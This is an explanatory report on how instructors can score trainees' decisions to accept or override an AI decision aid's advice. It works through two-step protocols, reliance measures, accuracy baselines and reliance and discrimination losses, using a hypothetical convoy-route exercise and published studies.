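# Scoring trainees' decisions to accept or override AI advice

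## What a trainee's reliance decision is and what a score must show

An AI decision aid is software that proposes an answer to a question a person still has to decide. Doctors use such aids to judge skin lesions, and military staffs have begun to use them in planning. When the person's answer differs from the aid's, the person has to choose between them, and that choice is a reliance decision. A training exercise with an AI aid produces dozens of these decisions, and an instructor needs a way to score them to know whether the trainees are learning to use the aid well.

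For example, a student on a staff course might have to judge whether a route will be passable for a supply convoy at 0600. After checking the map, the forecast and an engineer's report on a bridge, the student answers yes. The aid then answers no. The student can accept the advice by switching to no, or override it by staying with yes. Afterwards the instructor checks the answer key. If the correct answer is no, this was an AI-right case and the student should have switched. If it is yes, this was an AI-wrong case and the student was right to override the advice.

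Army officers already work with tools like this. Small Wars Journal's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment at the US Army Command and General Staff College that compared a conventional staff of 14 students with a team of two students and several AI agents on mission analysis, the second step of the Army's seven-step planning method. Three staff officers from a brigade of the 101st Airborne Division wrote for the Modern War Institute about a training rotation in Louisiana, where an AI tool turned the transcript of a 20-minute staff discussion into a draft brigade order half an hour later. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, call the effect of such tools on officers' own judgment unexplored.

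Most of the evidence on how people handle AI advice comes from civilians doing other tasks, such as spotting fake hotel reviews or pricing used cars. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on the subject, 20 of which used lay people or online crowd workers. Staff officers have more training and more at stake, so the percentages may not apply to them, although the logic of the scores does.

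### Trust and reliance

An instructor can't measure reliance by asking students how much they trust the aid, because trust and reliance are different things. *Trust in automation* (2004), an often-cited review by Lee and See, defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is a behaviour, which here means switching to the aid's answer. Trust makes reliance more likely but doesn't determine it. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to engage it, and a student who distrusts the aid may still accept its answer about a river crossing because they know nothing about rivers.

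Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022), in *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, argued from this that trust should be measured with questionnaires and reliance by observing behaviour, and that neither measure can replace the other. They cite an older experiment in which people rated some decision aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a less extreme result, a correlation of 0.425 between how much people said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed its recommendations. Self-report therefore accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. A questionnaire is useful as background, but a score for reliance decisions has to be based on the decisions themselves.

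Those decisions can go wrong through over-reliance, which means accepting wrong advice, or under-reliance, which means overriding right advice. Lee and See give larger-scale examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. For scoring, it is more useful to treat over-reliance and under-reliance as errors on single cases, as *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) does, than as traits of a person, because the same student can make both errors in one afternoon.

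Schemmer and colleagues also leave out every case in which the person's first answer matches the advice. If the student first answers yes, the aid says yes and the student's final answer is yes, nobody can tell whether the student relied on the aid or on the map. Only a disagreement case, where the first answer differs from the advice, shows a choice between the two.

The rate at which trainees follow wrong advice depends on which trials are counted. This is easy to get wrong in practice, as the best military experiment so far may illustrate. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports an experiment in which 236 West Point cadets identified aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. The cadets answered, received advice from what they were told was an AI or a human analyst, and could then keep or change their answer. Across 516 of the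 easier trials with AI advice, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of all trials and rejected right advice in 44.4% of all trials. Among only the trials with wrong advice, the paper's regression puts the rate of following it at 8.3%.

The 44.4% figure may make the cadets look more resistant to AI advice than they were. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only trials where the advice contradicted the cadet's first answer, and they report 516. But 236 cadets with five easier trials each, and AI advice in about 44% of trials, would produce roughly 519 AI-advised trials whether or not the cadet and the AI disagreed. The 516 therefore probably include trials where they agreed from the start, and a cadet who kept the same answer in those trials was not rejecting the advice.

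### Discrimination, response bias and calibration

An instructor wants to see discrimination, the ability to tell cases where the AI is right from cases where it is wrong. This is only possible if the AI's errors have some pattern. Schemmer and colleagues separate systematic errors, which a person can learn to recognise, from random errors, which have no recognisable signs. In *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter*, Wilcox and Pfaff (2025) found that Donovan, a generative AI system they used as a case study for the US Army, lacked computational and geospatial reasoning. This systematic weakness matters for the convoy because an officer who knows about it has a good reason to rework a route timing by hand.

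If the AI's errors were all random, trainees would gain nothing by judging its advice case by case. They would do best to always follow the AI if it is more accurate than they are on average, and never follow it if it is less accurate. An exercise meant to teach trainees to tell good advice from bad therefore has to include cases where the AI is wrong and there is some sign of the error that they could notice.

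Response bias is a general tendency to accept or override advice, whatever its quality. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) separates it from discrimination, the ability to tell good advice from bad, in a reanalysis of ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions. Two students may be equally good at recognising when the aid is wrong, yet one overrides it on slight evidence and the other needs near-proof. Response bias can also differ when accuracy is the same. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that an aid's design can change how much evidence people require before they decide, and that measures of accuracy and agreement do not reveal the change.

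In Berger and colleagues' model, leaning towards acceptance improves results when the AI is more accurate than the person, so a lean is not always a fault. But discrimination is a separate skill, and when a course shifts trainees' lean, that does not teach them to spot errors.

A trainee who states probabilities is well calibrated if those probabilities match how often the aid is right. For example, across all the cases where the trainee says the aid is 80% likely to be right, it should be right about 80% of the time. (Lee and See use "calibration" more loosely, to mean trust that matches what the automation can do.) Good calibration doesn't require any discrimination between good and bad advice. If the aid is right in 80 of 100 cases, a trainee who writes "80%" for every case is perfectly calibrated.

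### A running example

In a hypothetical exercise of 100 yes-or-no questions like the one about the convoy, the AI is right on 80. The trainee's first answer, given before seeing the advice, is right on 65. The cases divide as follows.

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trainee's first answer right | 52 | 13 | 65 |
| Trainee's first answer wrong | 28 | 7 | 35 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

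These numbers assume that the trainee's mistakes are independent of the AI's (80% of 65 is 52, and 80% of 35 is 28). There are only two possible answers, so when the trainee and the AI are both wrong, they give the same answer. They therefore agree in 59 cases, 52 where both are right and 7 where both are wrong. They disagree in the other 41, and in each of those exactly one of them is right.

The AI is right in 28 of the 41 disagreement cases, or 68%, well below its 80% overall. The trainee's own answer carries information, so a disagreement is some evidence against the AI. A trainee who has heard that the AI is "right 80% of the time" and applies that figure when they disagree with it will overrate its advice.

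These proportions are similar to what researchers find. Across Berger and colleagues' ten datasets, the AI was right 77% of the time. In 21% of all cases it disagreed with the person and was right, and in 13% it disagreed and was wrong.

Four invented trainees do the exercise. They all start with the same first answers and keep them when the AI agrees. They differ only in what they do in the 41 cases where it disagrees.

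| Response pattern | Right advice accepted (of 28) | Wrong advice accepted (of 13) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blanket trust | 28 | 13 |
| Blanket distrust | 0 | 0 |
| Balanced trainee | 21 | 3 |
| Cautious trainee | 14 | 1 |

Blanket trust means accepting the advice in every disagreement case, and blanket distrust means overriding it in every one. A trainee could follow either policy without thinking about roads or bridges or rereading the question. The Balanced trainee and the Cautious trainee both discriminate, since each accepts a much larger share of the right advice than of the wrong. The Balanced trainee accepts seven more pieces of right advice than the Cautious one, but also two more pieces of wrong advice. Whether that is better overall depends on how harmful a blocked convoy is compared with a needless detour.

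Both trainees are better than most people at telling right advice from wrong. In Berger and colleagues' data, people who disagreed with the AI adopted its advice in 34% of the cases where it was right and kept their own answer in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. At those rates, a trainee in the running example would accept the AI's advice in nine or ten of the 28 cases where it was right and two or three of the 13 where it was wrong.

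### Two tests for a score

A rising score can mean that people have learned to tell right advice from wrong, or only that they accept advice more often. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this problem. In the study, 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from the language model GPT-5.1. The experimenters chose the cars so that the advice was right in exactly 75% of cases. One group saw only the AI's overall verdict. Another also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical data, each with a written explanation. Accuracy was 61.8% in the first group and 66.9% in the second, which looks like a success for the richer display.

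Mishra and colleagues then split the results by whether the AI was right. When it was right, people with the richer display followed its advice in 77.4% of cases, against 67.8% for the other group. When it was wrong, they overrode it in 35.4% of cases, against 43.8%. They followed the AI more often whether it was right or wrong, which raised their overall score because the AI was usually right. Someone who accepted every verdict without reading it would have scored 75% and beaten both groups.

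Any score for reliance decisions should therefore face two tests.

A score should rise with discrimination, the trainee's ability to tell right advice from wrong. The Balanced trainee accepts 24 pieces of advice, of which 21 are right and 3 are wrong. Suppose that after more practice the trainee still accepts 24, but 22 are right and 2 are wrong. The trainee's judgment has improved with no change in the lean towards the AI, so the score should go up. Some common measures would not. One is how often people agree with the AI, which eight of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review reported. The trainee's final answer matches the AI's in 83 of the 100 cases both before and after the practice.

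A trainee who accepts all advice, or overrides all of it, has not shown that they can tell right advice from wrong, and should not score well. The count of right advice accepted rises with the extra practice, from 21 to 22, but it gives full marks to a trainee who accepts everything. The count of wrong advice resisted gives full marks to one who overrides everything.

The blanket-policy test suits training, even though always accepting the AI's advice can be the best policy in an operation. Some researchers define appropriate reliance as whatever produces the best joint result. Schemmer and colleagues cite one such argument, that a person who is right 50% of the time should always rely on automation that is right 99% of the time. This is a reasonable objection to the test, and hard to fault as advice for an operation. But a training exercise is meant to find out whether the trainee would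 notice the AI's errors, such as a missed bridge. A trainee who accepts everything only reproduces the AI's accuracy, which an instructor with an answer key already knows.

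## Recording each decision so that it can be scored

An instructor who collects only final answers can't identify the 41 disagreement cases in the running example. The usual solution is to ask trainees for an answer both before and after they see the advice. Schemmer and colleagues took this two-step protocol from research on human advisers, in which a "judge" decides, hears from an "advisor" and then decides again.

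### The two-step protocol

Each case goes through the same steps:

1. The instructor fixes the answer key.
2. The trainee studies the case without the AI and gives a first answer, which the software locks.
3. The AI's advice appears.
4. The trainee gives a final answer, which may be the same as the first.
5. If the course scores probabilities, the trainee states as a percentage how likely it is that the AI is right.

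The answer key takes the most preparation. Schemmer and colleagues knew which of their hotel reviews were fake because crowd workers had made them up. In the colonoscopy data that Berger and colleagues reanalysed, laboratory examination of tissue settled each diagnosis. In a staff course, the instructor can script the scenario, for example by deciding that a bridge is down and planting a sign of it in the engineer's report. If the key comes from a panel of experienced officers, marking a decision wrong means only that the panel disagreed with it. The panel should settle its answer before reading the AI's, since a fluent wrong answer can persuade its members as well as trainees.

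For step 5, Schemmer and colleagues asked people to rate their confidence in their own decision on a seven-point scale, before and after the advice. A percentage is better for scoring because, unlike "5 out of 7", an instructor can compare it with how often the trainee is right. Asking for it after the final answer keeps the question from prompting a change of mind.

The first answer also makes a benchmark possible. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) points out that a researcher who has both the person's own prediction and the AI's can work out the best result anyone could get by combining them, then compare the person's actual result with it.

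### The eight combinations

The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. The last column shows how many of the Balanced trainee's 100 cases fall into each combination.

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | What the trainee did | Cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Kept a wrong answer that matched the AI's | 7 |
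| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Dropped a wrong answer that matched the AI's | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Overrode right advice | 7 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Accepted right advice | 21 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Accepted wrong advice | 3 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Overrode wrong advice | 10 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Dropped a right answer that matched the AI's | 0 |
| Right | Right | Right | Kept a right answer that matched the AI's | 52 |

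In a yes-or-no exercise, the top two and bottom two rows are the 59 agreement cases. Blanket trust and blanket distrust produce identical records in all of them, so these cases provide no evidence about reliance. The two rows with zeros are for trainees who switch away from an answer the AI agreed with. For example, a trainee who answers yes, sees the AI answer yes and then switches to no has followed neither the AI nor their own first judgment. Schemmer and colleagues doubt that this counts as reliance. The trainee may have reread the engineer's report or pressed the wrong key.

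When a question has more than two possible answers, the trainee and the AI can both be wrong and still disagree. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025), 46 people decided whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. Suppose the patient has a cold, the participant says influenza and the AI says dengue. If the participant then switches to dengue, they have accepted wrong advice. But a log that stores only whether each answer was right would show three wrong answers, just as it would if the participant and the AI had given the same wrong answer from the start. The log therefore has to store the answers themselves.

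### Three views of the same record

Researchers disagree about what to call these combinations. Raees and Papangelis narrowed 729 search results to 22 studies and found three competing views of appropriate reliance, which they call the traditional view (ten studies), the appropriateness view (ten) and the dominance view (two).

Suppose the convoy's route is impassable. The student first answers that it is passable, the AI gives the same answer, and the student keeps it. The traditional view compares only the advice with the final answer, so it classifies this as over-reliance because the student ended up with the AI's wrong answer. The appropriateness view, which comes from Schemmer and colleagues, leaves the case unlabelled and excludes it. The dominance view classifies cases by whether the AI's influence on people is beneficial or harmful, and it labels this one "detrimental reliance".

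The choice of view can change a trainee's grade a good deal. The Balanced trainee over-relies in 10 of the 20 AI-wrong cases by the traditional count, but in 3 of 13 by the appropriateness count. Even the trainee with blanket distrust, who never accepts advice, over-relies in 7 of 20 cases by the traditional count. The general reason, according to Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, is that without an answer recorded before the advice, nobody can separate reliance from a result that would have happened anyway.

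The appropriateness view fits best for grading the choice between one's own answer and the AI's, and Schemmer and colleagues' two ratios, relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, follow it. However, it doesn't show an instructor whether students double-check advice they already agree with. The traditional view has some merit here, because those seven cases are real mistakes that would put convoys on bad roads in an operation.

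The dominance view also uses "over-reliance" differently. Switching from a wrong first answer to the AI's right one counts as good under the other two views, but the dominance view labels it "beneficial over-reliance". Its scores are odds ratios. As Casolin and colleagues define it, the ratio for automation bias is the odds of giving up a right answer for wrong advice divided by the odds of keeping it. For the Balanced trainee, that is 3/97 divided by 10/90, or about 0.28. A value above 1 would mean that the trainee gave up more right answers than they kept. For blanket trust, the ratio is undefined because the trainee kept none, which makes the divisor zero.

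### Showing the advice at once

The alternative to the two-step protocol is to show the case and the advice together and record one answer. This is closer to how an officer would use many planning tools, where the AI's draft is already on the screen, but it doesn't show what the officer would have thought without the draft.

Of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a protocol with two or more steps and 4 showed the advice from the start (some papers did both). These counts don't show that two steps are normal outside the laboratory, because the reviewers excluded studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching. Most of the measures they were looking for need an answer recorded before the advice is shown.

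Committing to a first answer can also make people reluctant to change it. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) found a substantial "self-anchoring bias" in doctors' decisions about MRI scans, which undermined the help the AI could have given. But showing the advice at once may make people reluctant to depart from the AI's answer instead. An experiment on predicting rearrests, one of Berger and colleagues' sources, tried both orders, and its designers called the group that saw the AI's prediction first the "anchoring condition".

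The two-step protocol is therefore a form of training as well as a way of recording decisions. *Five Degrees of Separation* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2025) classes it as deliberate friction, meant to stop people relying on the AI without thinking. The study compared several ways of combining doctors and AI in four medical tasks. Showing the advice at once gave the best accuracy only for reading electrocardiograms, at 82%. For MRI scans, X-rays and endoscopy, the best method was to hide the AI's answer from the doctor and call in a second doctor when the first disagreed with the AI. Because the best method varied with the task, a score earned in two steps may not hold when the advice comes first. An instructor could get some idea of whether it does by showing the advice at once in a few cases near the end of a course.

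First answers can also drift during an exercise. After registering their plan, von Felten and colleagues noticed that repeated contact with the AI could influence the answers people gave before seeing its advice, so they added the trial number to their analysis. By case 80, the previous 79 pieces of advice may have influenced a student's first answer about a river crossing. Trainees who know the scoring rule may also have a reason to enter false first answers.

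### Estimating acceptance without a first answer

If the advice has to appear at once, a control group that does the same cases without AI can stand in for the missing first answers. Berger and colleagues did this for four of their ten datasets. For each case, they used the share of the control group that disagreed with the AI as the most the advice could have changed. They then measured how much closer the group with advice was to the AI's answer, and divided that by the share.

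Suppose 20 students judge the convoy route without AI, and 12 of them (60%) say it is passable. Another 20 see the AI's "no" alongside the case, and 7 of them (35%) say it is passable. The share could have fallen by as much as 60 percentage points and fell by 25, so the estimated acceptance rate is 25/60, or 42%.

This estimate is for the group, so it can't show which students changed their minds. It also assumes that the two groups are equally good at the task. With 20 students in each, one unusually able syndicate could produce the whole difference. Berger and colleagues set the rate to zero when everyone in the control group already agreed with the AI, which lowers the average. Those cases had no disagreement to resolve, so an instructor would do better to leave them out.

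A course with more time can get individual records by running the exercise twice. In one of the colonoscopy studies that Berger and colleagues used, 21 doctors diagnosed 504 video clips without the AI's diagnosis, then diagnosed the same clips with it at least two weeks later. The delay probably made the doctors less attached to their first answers, but some will have changed their minds for reasons unrelated to the AI.

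### Advice that is not yes or no

A language model may propose a whole course of action, such as sending a convoy by the northern route at 0400, crossing the stone bridge and refuelling at the depot. A student can accept the timing, reject the bridge and rewrite the rest. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have mostly tested reliance measures on accept-or-reject advice with a fixed right answer, and have barely explored what measures generative AI would need.

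One solution is to split the plan into claims that the instructor can check, such as whether the bridge will carry the heaviest vehicle, whether the convoy can arrive by 0600, and whether the depot holds enough fuel. The student answers a question about each claim before seeing the plan and again afterwards, and each question is treated as an ordinary case with its own answer key. The instructor should generate the plan once and give everyone the same text, because a language model may write a different plan each time. The questions also hint at where to look, since a student who is asked about the bridge will examine it. Including questions about sound parts of the plan makes the hint less useful.

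The instructor also needs a rule for vague advice. In another of Berger and colleagues' datasets, ChatGPT commented on 40 news headlines, and the original researchers coded each comment as "true", "false" or "unsure". They counted "unsure" as wrong. The model was unsure about 65% of the true headlines and called 20% of them false, so it was scored as right on only 15%. Leaving out the unsure comments would have raised that to 43%. With a separate code for "no clear advice", the instructor doesn't have to count vague advice as wrong.

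The plan should be split for the grader but shown whole to the trainee. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, showing people that the AI's photo-based and data-based verdicts agreed made them follow its overall advice more, even though the advice was no more likely to be right when the verdicts agreed. Showing people that the verdicts conflicted did not change how much they followed the advice.

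Ranking options is another way to get decisions that can be scored. A student ranks courses of action A, B and C, sees the AI's ranking and ranks them again. This gives three yes-or-no questions: whether A is better than B, B better than C, and A better than C. If the student's order is A, B, C and the AI's is B, A, C, they disagree only about A and B. The three comparisons depend on each other, so they provide less evidence than three separate cases.

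Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested both forms of help in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, using questions on which the model GPT-5-mini was least confident. When people saw the model's two likeliest answers with explanations, their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. Splitting questions into subtasks raised accuracy by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts but did not raise it on three sets of questions about deception, probably because the subtasks covered what a conversation was about and not whether someone in it was being deceptive. Military deception poses the same problem for a claim-by-claim score, because every report of enemy movement may be true while the overall picture is false.

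Scoring a plan claim by claim also misses what the plan leaves out and whether its parts work together. Some questions have no answer key, such as how much risk to the drivers is worth an earlier delivery. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) makes this point about personal and moral advice, and cites earlier work showing that people who agree with an AI's conclusion may examine its reasoning less. *Over-Relying on Reliance* (2025) argues that measures of trust, reliance and acceptance miss other ways AI can help clinicians. For example, a bad plan might remind a student to ask about fuel, but the student's score for overriding the plan won't reflect that help.

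### The minimum log

The log needs one row per trainee per case, or one row per trainee per claim when the advice is a plan. This row records a student who changed their mind about the convoy.

| Field | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Trainee | 07 |
| Case, and its place in the exercise | Convoy route, 23rd |
| Protocol (two-step, advice at once, or no AI) | Two-step |
| Answer key | No |
| First answer | Yes |
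| Advice as shown | No |
| Final answer | No |
| Stated probability that the AI is right (optional) | 70% |

Software can work out the rest from these fields: this was an AI-right case and a disagreement case, and the student accepted the advice.

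## Scoring the accuracy of the final decision

The simplest and most common score an instructor can take from the log is final accuracy, the share of final answers that match the answer key. Raees and Papangelis found it in 16 of their 22 experiments. In the running example, the four trainees' scores differ only because of the 41 disagreement cases.

| Response pattern | Both right from the start | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice overridden | Final accuracy (of 100) |
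| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blanket trust | 52 | 28 | 0 | 80 |
| Blanket distrust | 52 | 0 | 13 | 65 |
| Balanced trainee | 52 | 21 | 10 | 83 |
| Cautious trainee | 52 | 14 | 12 | 78 |

A trainee who accepted every AI answer without opening the engineer's report would score two points higher on accuracy than the Cautious trainee, who caught 12 of the AI's 13 errors in the disagreement cases. An instructor who ranked students by accuracy would therefore rank the Cautious trainee lower.

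Accuracy passes one of the two tests, because the Balanced trainee's score rises from 83 to 85 after the extra practice that replaces one wrong acceptance with a right one. It fails the other, the blanket-policy test, because a student can score 80 without using any judgment.

There is still a good case for reporting final accuracy, because it is the result a command wants. A convoy needs a passable road regardless of how the staff officer reached the answer. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) judged 1,626 people in experiments by their final accuracy. They argued that a rational developer would pair a person with an AI only if the pair did better than either alone. They also cited earlier work in which substitute measures, such as how well people could guess the AI's answer, gave misleading results.

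Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, use a thought experiment to defend scoring the accuracy of the final decision. Avery and Blake sort images into 1,000 classes. Alone, Avery is right 80% of the time and Blake 50%. Their AI is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations always let both of them tell when it is right. Both therefore accept its advice whenever it is right and override it otherwise. Avery's final decisions are right 82% of the time and Blake's 55%, yet both would get the same score for reliance.

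That is persuasive for choosing a team, but the example counts against it for a course on using the aid. The 27-point gap comes entirely from skill at sorting images, and Blake has nothing left to learn about when to accept advice.

### Comparing with the better of the two

The usual fix is to subtract the accuracy of the person alone or the AI alone, whichever is higher, from the final accuracy. Researchers call final accuracy above both "complementary performance" or "synergy". In the running example, the AI alone is more accurate, with 80. The Balanced trainee therefore scores +3, the Cautious trainee −2, blanket trust 0 and blanket distrust −15. This is an improvement because no blanket policy can score above zero, but the Cautious trainee still ranks below blanket trust.

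A trainee who accepted all of the AI's advice would get 80 answers right. Each override of wrong advice adds one to that total, and each override of right advice subtracts one. The Balanced trainee overrode wrong advice 10 times and right advice 7 times, and so finished with 83 right answers. The Cautious trainee overrode wrong advice 12 times and right advice 14 times, and finished with 78.

In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) prove the general rule for people who never drop an answer that the AI agrees with. Their final decisions are more accurate than both the AI's advice and their own first answers exactly when they override wrong advice more often than right advice and accept right advice more often than wrong advice.

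Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi examined seven clinical datasets. In only three were the final decisions more accurate than both the clinicians' first answers and the AI. In one of the other four, radiologists reading knee scans overrode wrong advice 202 times and right advice 238 times. Their final decisions were 77% accurate, compared with 80% for the AI. In the colonoscopy study with 504 video clips, doctors overrode wrong advice 954 times and right advice 251 times. Their final decisions were 80% accurate, compared with 77% for their first answers and 73% for the AI.

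In all three successes the clinicians were more accurate than the AI on their own, and in all four failures the AI was more accurate. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found the same pattern across 106 experiments. People with AI did better than people alone, but on average they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone and the AI alone. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, and when the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 worse than the AI alone.

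Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that used the same set-up for different tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have scored higher by accepting all of its advice. On photographs of birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust themselves.

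A student's chance of beating the AI therefore depends on the aid and on how good the student is at the task before being taught about reliance. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared AIs that were each correct 66% of the time but differed in how well their stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, a rise of 0.1 was associated with about 2 more percentage points of accuracy relative to the better of the two. Equally able students could therefore get different scores on two courses that use different aids.

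These averages may understate what a course can achieve, because most experiments give people little chance to learn. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a reanalysis of earlier studies, found relatively better results where people learned how their decisions had turned out.

### Splitting the shortfall into two losses

The comparison with the AI shows that the Cautious trainee fell short, but not whether they accepted too little advice or accepted it in the wrong cases. Guo, Wu, Hartline and Hullman (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, distinguish these two problems by imagining a rational decision-maker who does the same exercise. This decision-maker sees the case file, the trainee's first answer and the AI's answer, and must pick one of the two answers. They know how often the AI is right in each kind of case, but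 they don't have the answer key.

Suppose a careful reader could sort the 41 disagreement cases by what is in the file.

| What the file shows | Cases | AI right | Trainee right | Best choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A recent report supports the AI's answer | 18 | 18 | 0 | Accept |
| Nothing favours either answer | 12 | 8 | 4 | Accept |
| The answer depends on a route timing, which this AI often gets wrong | 11 | 2 | 9 | Override |

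The calculation for the Balanced trainee then goes as follows.

1. **Find the rational baseline.** This is the best score from always following the same party. The AI scores 80 and the trainee's first answers score 65, so the baseline is 80.
2. **Find the rational benchmark.** The ideal decision-maker accepts the AI's answer in the 18 supported cases and the 12 unclear ones, and overrides it in the 11 timing cases. With the 52 cases where both were right, that gives 52 + 18 + 8 + 9 = 87.
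3. **Find the trainee's acceptance rate.** The Balanced trainee accepted advice in 24 of the 41 disagreement cases, or 59%. The ideal decision-maker accepts it in 30, or 73%.
4. **Find the best possible score at the trainee's own rate.** With only 24 acceptances, the ideal decision-maker would use 18 on the supported cases and 6 on the unclear ones. On average the AI would be right in 4 of those 6, and the trainee in 2 of the other 6 unclear cases. The score is 52 + 18 + 4 + 2 + 9 = 85.
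5. **Subtract to get the reliance loss.** The benchmark of 87 minus 85 is 2. These are the points lost by accepting too much or too little advice.
6. **Subtract to get the discrimination loss.** The best score of 85 minus the trainee's actual 83 is 2. These are the points lost by accepting advice in the wrong cases.

Guo and colleagues call the 7 points between baseline and benchmark the value of rational complementation, which is the most that judging case by case could add. They divide both losses by it so that researchers can compare experiments. If R₀ is the baseline, R the benchmark, Rᵐ the best score at the person's own acceptance rate and B their actual score, then:

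Reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / (R − R₀)

Discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / (R − R₀)

The Balanced trainee's losses are each 2/7, or 0.29. Within one exercise, plain points are easier to read.

| Response pattern | Advice accepted (of 41) | Best score at that rate | Actual score | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blanket trust | 41 | 80 | 80 | 7 | 0 |
| Blanket distrust | 0 | 65 | 65 | 22 | 0 |
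| Balanced trainee | 24 | 85 | 83 | 2 | 2 |
| Cautious trainee | 15 | 80 | 78 | 7 | 2 |

The Cautious trainee loses no more points than the Balanced one from failing to tell good advice from bad. The 5-point gap between them comes entirely from the Cautious trainee accepting too little advice. With more practice at spotting the AI's errors, the Cautious trainee could gain 2 points at their present acceptance rate, but they could gain up to 7 by accepting advice more readily.

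Both blanket policies always have a discrimination loss of zero. There is only one way to accept all 41 pieces of advice and one way to override them all, so the actual score is also the best possible score at that acceptance rate. An instructor who looked only at discrimination loss would rank the two students who never thought about the advice above the two who did.

Reliance loss is just as misleading on its own. A student who accepted 30 of the 41 at random would have no reliance loss, because 30 is the ideal number. On average they would score about 76, with a discrimination loss of 11.

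The two losses have to be read together, and they are more useful for explaining a score than for replacing it. Their sum is the distance from 87, so it ranks trainees exactly as final accuracy does. Blanket trust loses 7 points and the Cautious trainee loses 9. Grading discrimination separately requires another kind of measure, such as d-prime from signal detection theory.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) makes a related split but uses the person working alone as the baseline. It takes the most anyone could gain from the AI's information and subtracts a penalty for misusing it. By analogy, the Cautious trainee could have gained 22 points over their first answers but lost 9 through misuse, leaving a gain of 13. A trainee may find this fairer than being told they did two points worse than the AI.

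Everything in the framework depends on the benchmark, and the benchmark depends on what counts as a visible cue. If every case file is unique, a program that looks for patterns in the log can match each file to its result after the fact. The benchmark then rises to 93, because the ideal decision-maker gets all 41 disagreement cases right, and the Balanced trainee's losses increase from 2 and 2 to 4 and 6.

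Guo and colleagues treat that figure as an upper bound. For a lower bound, they group similar cases and check on held-out data that the groups aren't too fine. An instructor who writes the cases can instead list the cues in each file before anyone does the exercise, which is easier.

### Three experiments reanalysed

Guo and colleagues applied the framework to three earlier experiments. The most useful result concerns the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, which used tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good, so that each had errors the other could correct. On 20 questions from a law-school admission test, the AI was right 65% of the time and unaided people in a pilot study were right 67% of the time. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were about a fifth more accurate than people working alone, which was complementary performance.

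Adding explanations didn't significantly improve on this. Explaining the AI's preferred answer tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong, so people seem to have accepted too much advice.

The reanalysis found that people did accept more advice than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this lowered their scores very little, because the best possible score at their acceptance rate was close to the benchmark. Most of the shortfall was discrimination loss, meaning that they accepted nearly the right amount of advice but on the wrong questions. A general warning that the AI makes mistakes would have helped them little, because they needed help telling which answers were sound.

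There are two reasons for caution. People in this experiment saw the advice immediately, so Guo and colleagues had to model their first answers from how people answer each question. The main analysis also used the upper-bound benchmark, although grouping the cases gave the same pattern.

The second experiment, by Lai and Tan, asked people to spot fake hotel reviews. According to Bansal and colleagues, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI 87%, and people with the AI 75%. Guo and colleagues found that the benchmark was barely higher than the AI's own score, so even perfect use of the human answers would have added almost nothing. This made the experiment a poor test of complementary performance. An instructor can check for this problem before a course by comparing the baseline and benchmark on a pilot group. If the gap is close to zero, the scores will hardly reflect good judgment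 about the AI.

The hotel-review data also show why the split is useful. Reliance loss was similar whether people were told how accurate the AI was or shown highlights of the words that influenced it, but discrimination loss was smaller for those told the accuracy.

The third experiment compared predictions of rearrest made with and without a first answer, and there was no clear difference in accuracy. Guo and colleagues found that giving a first answer reduced reliance loss and slightly increased discrimination loss.

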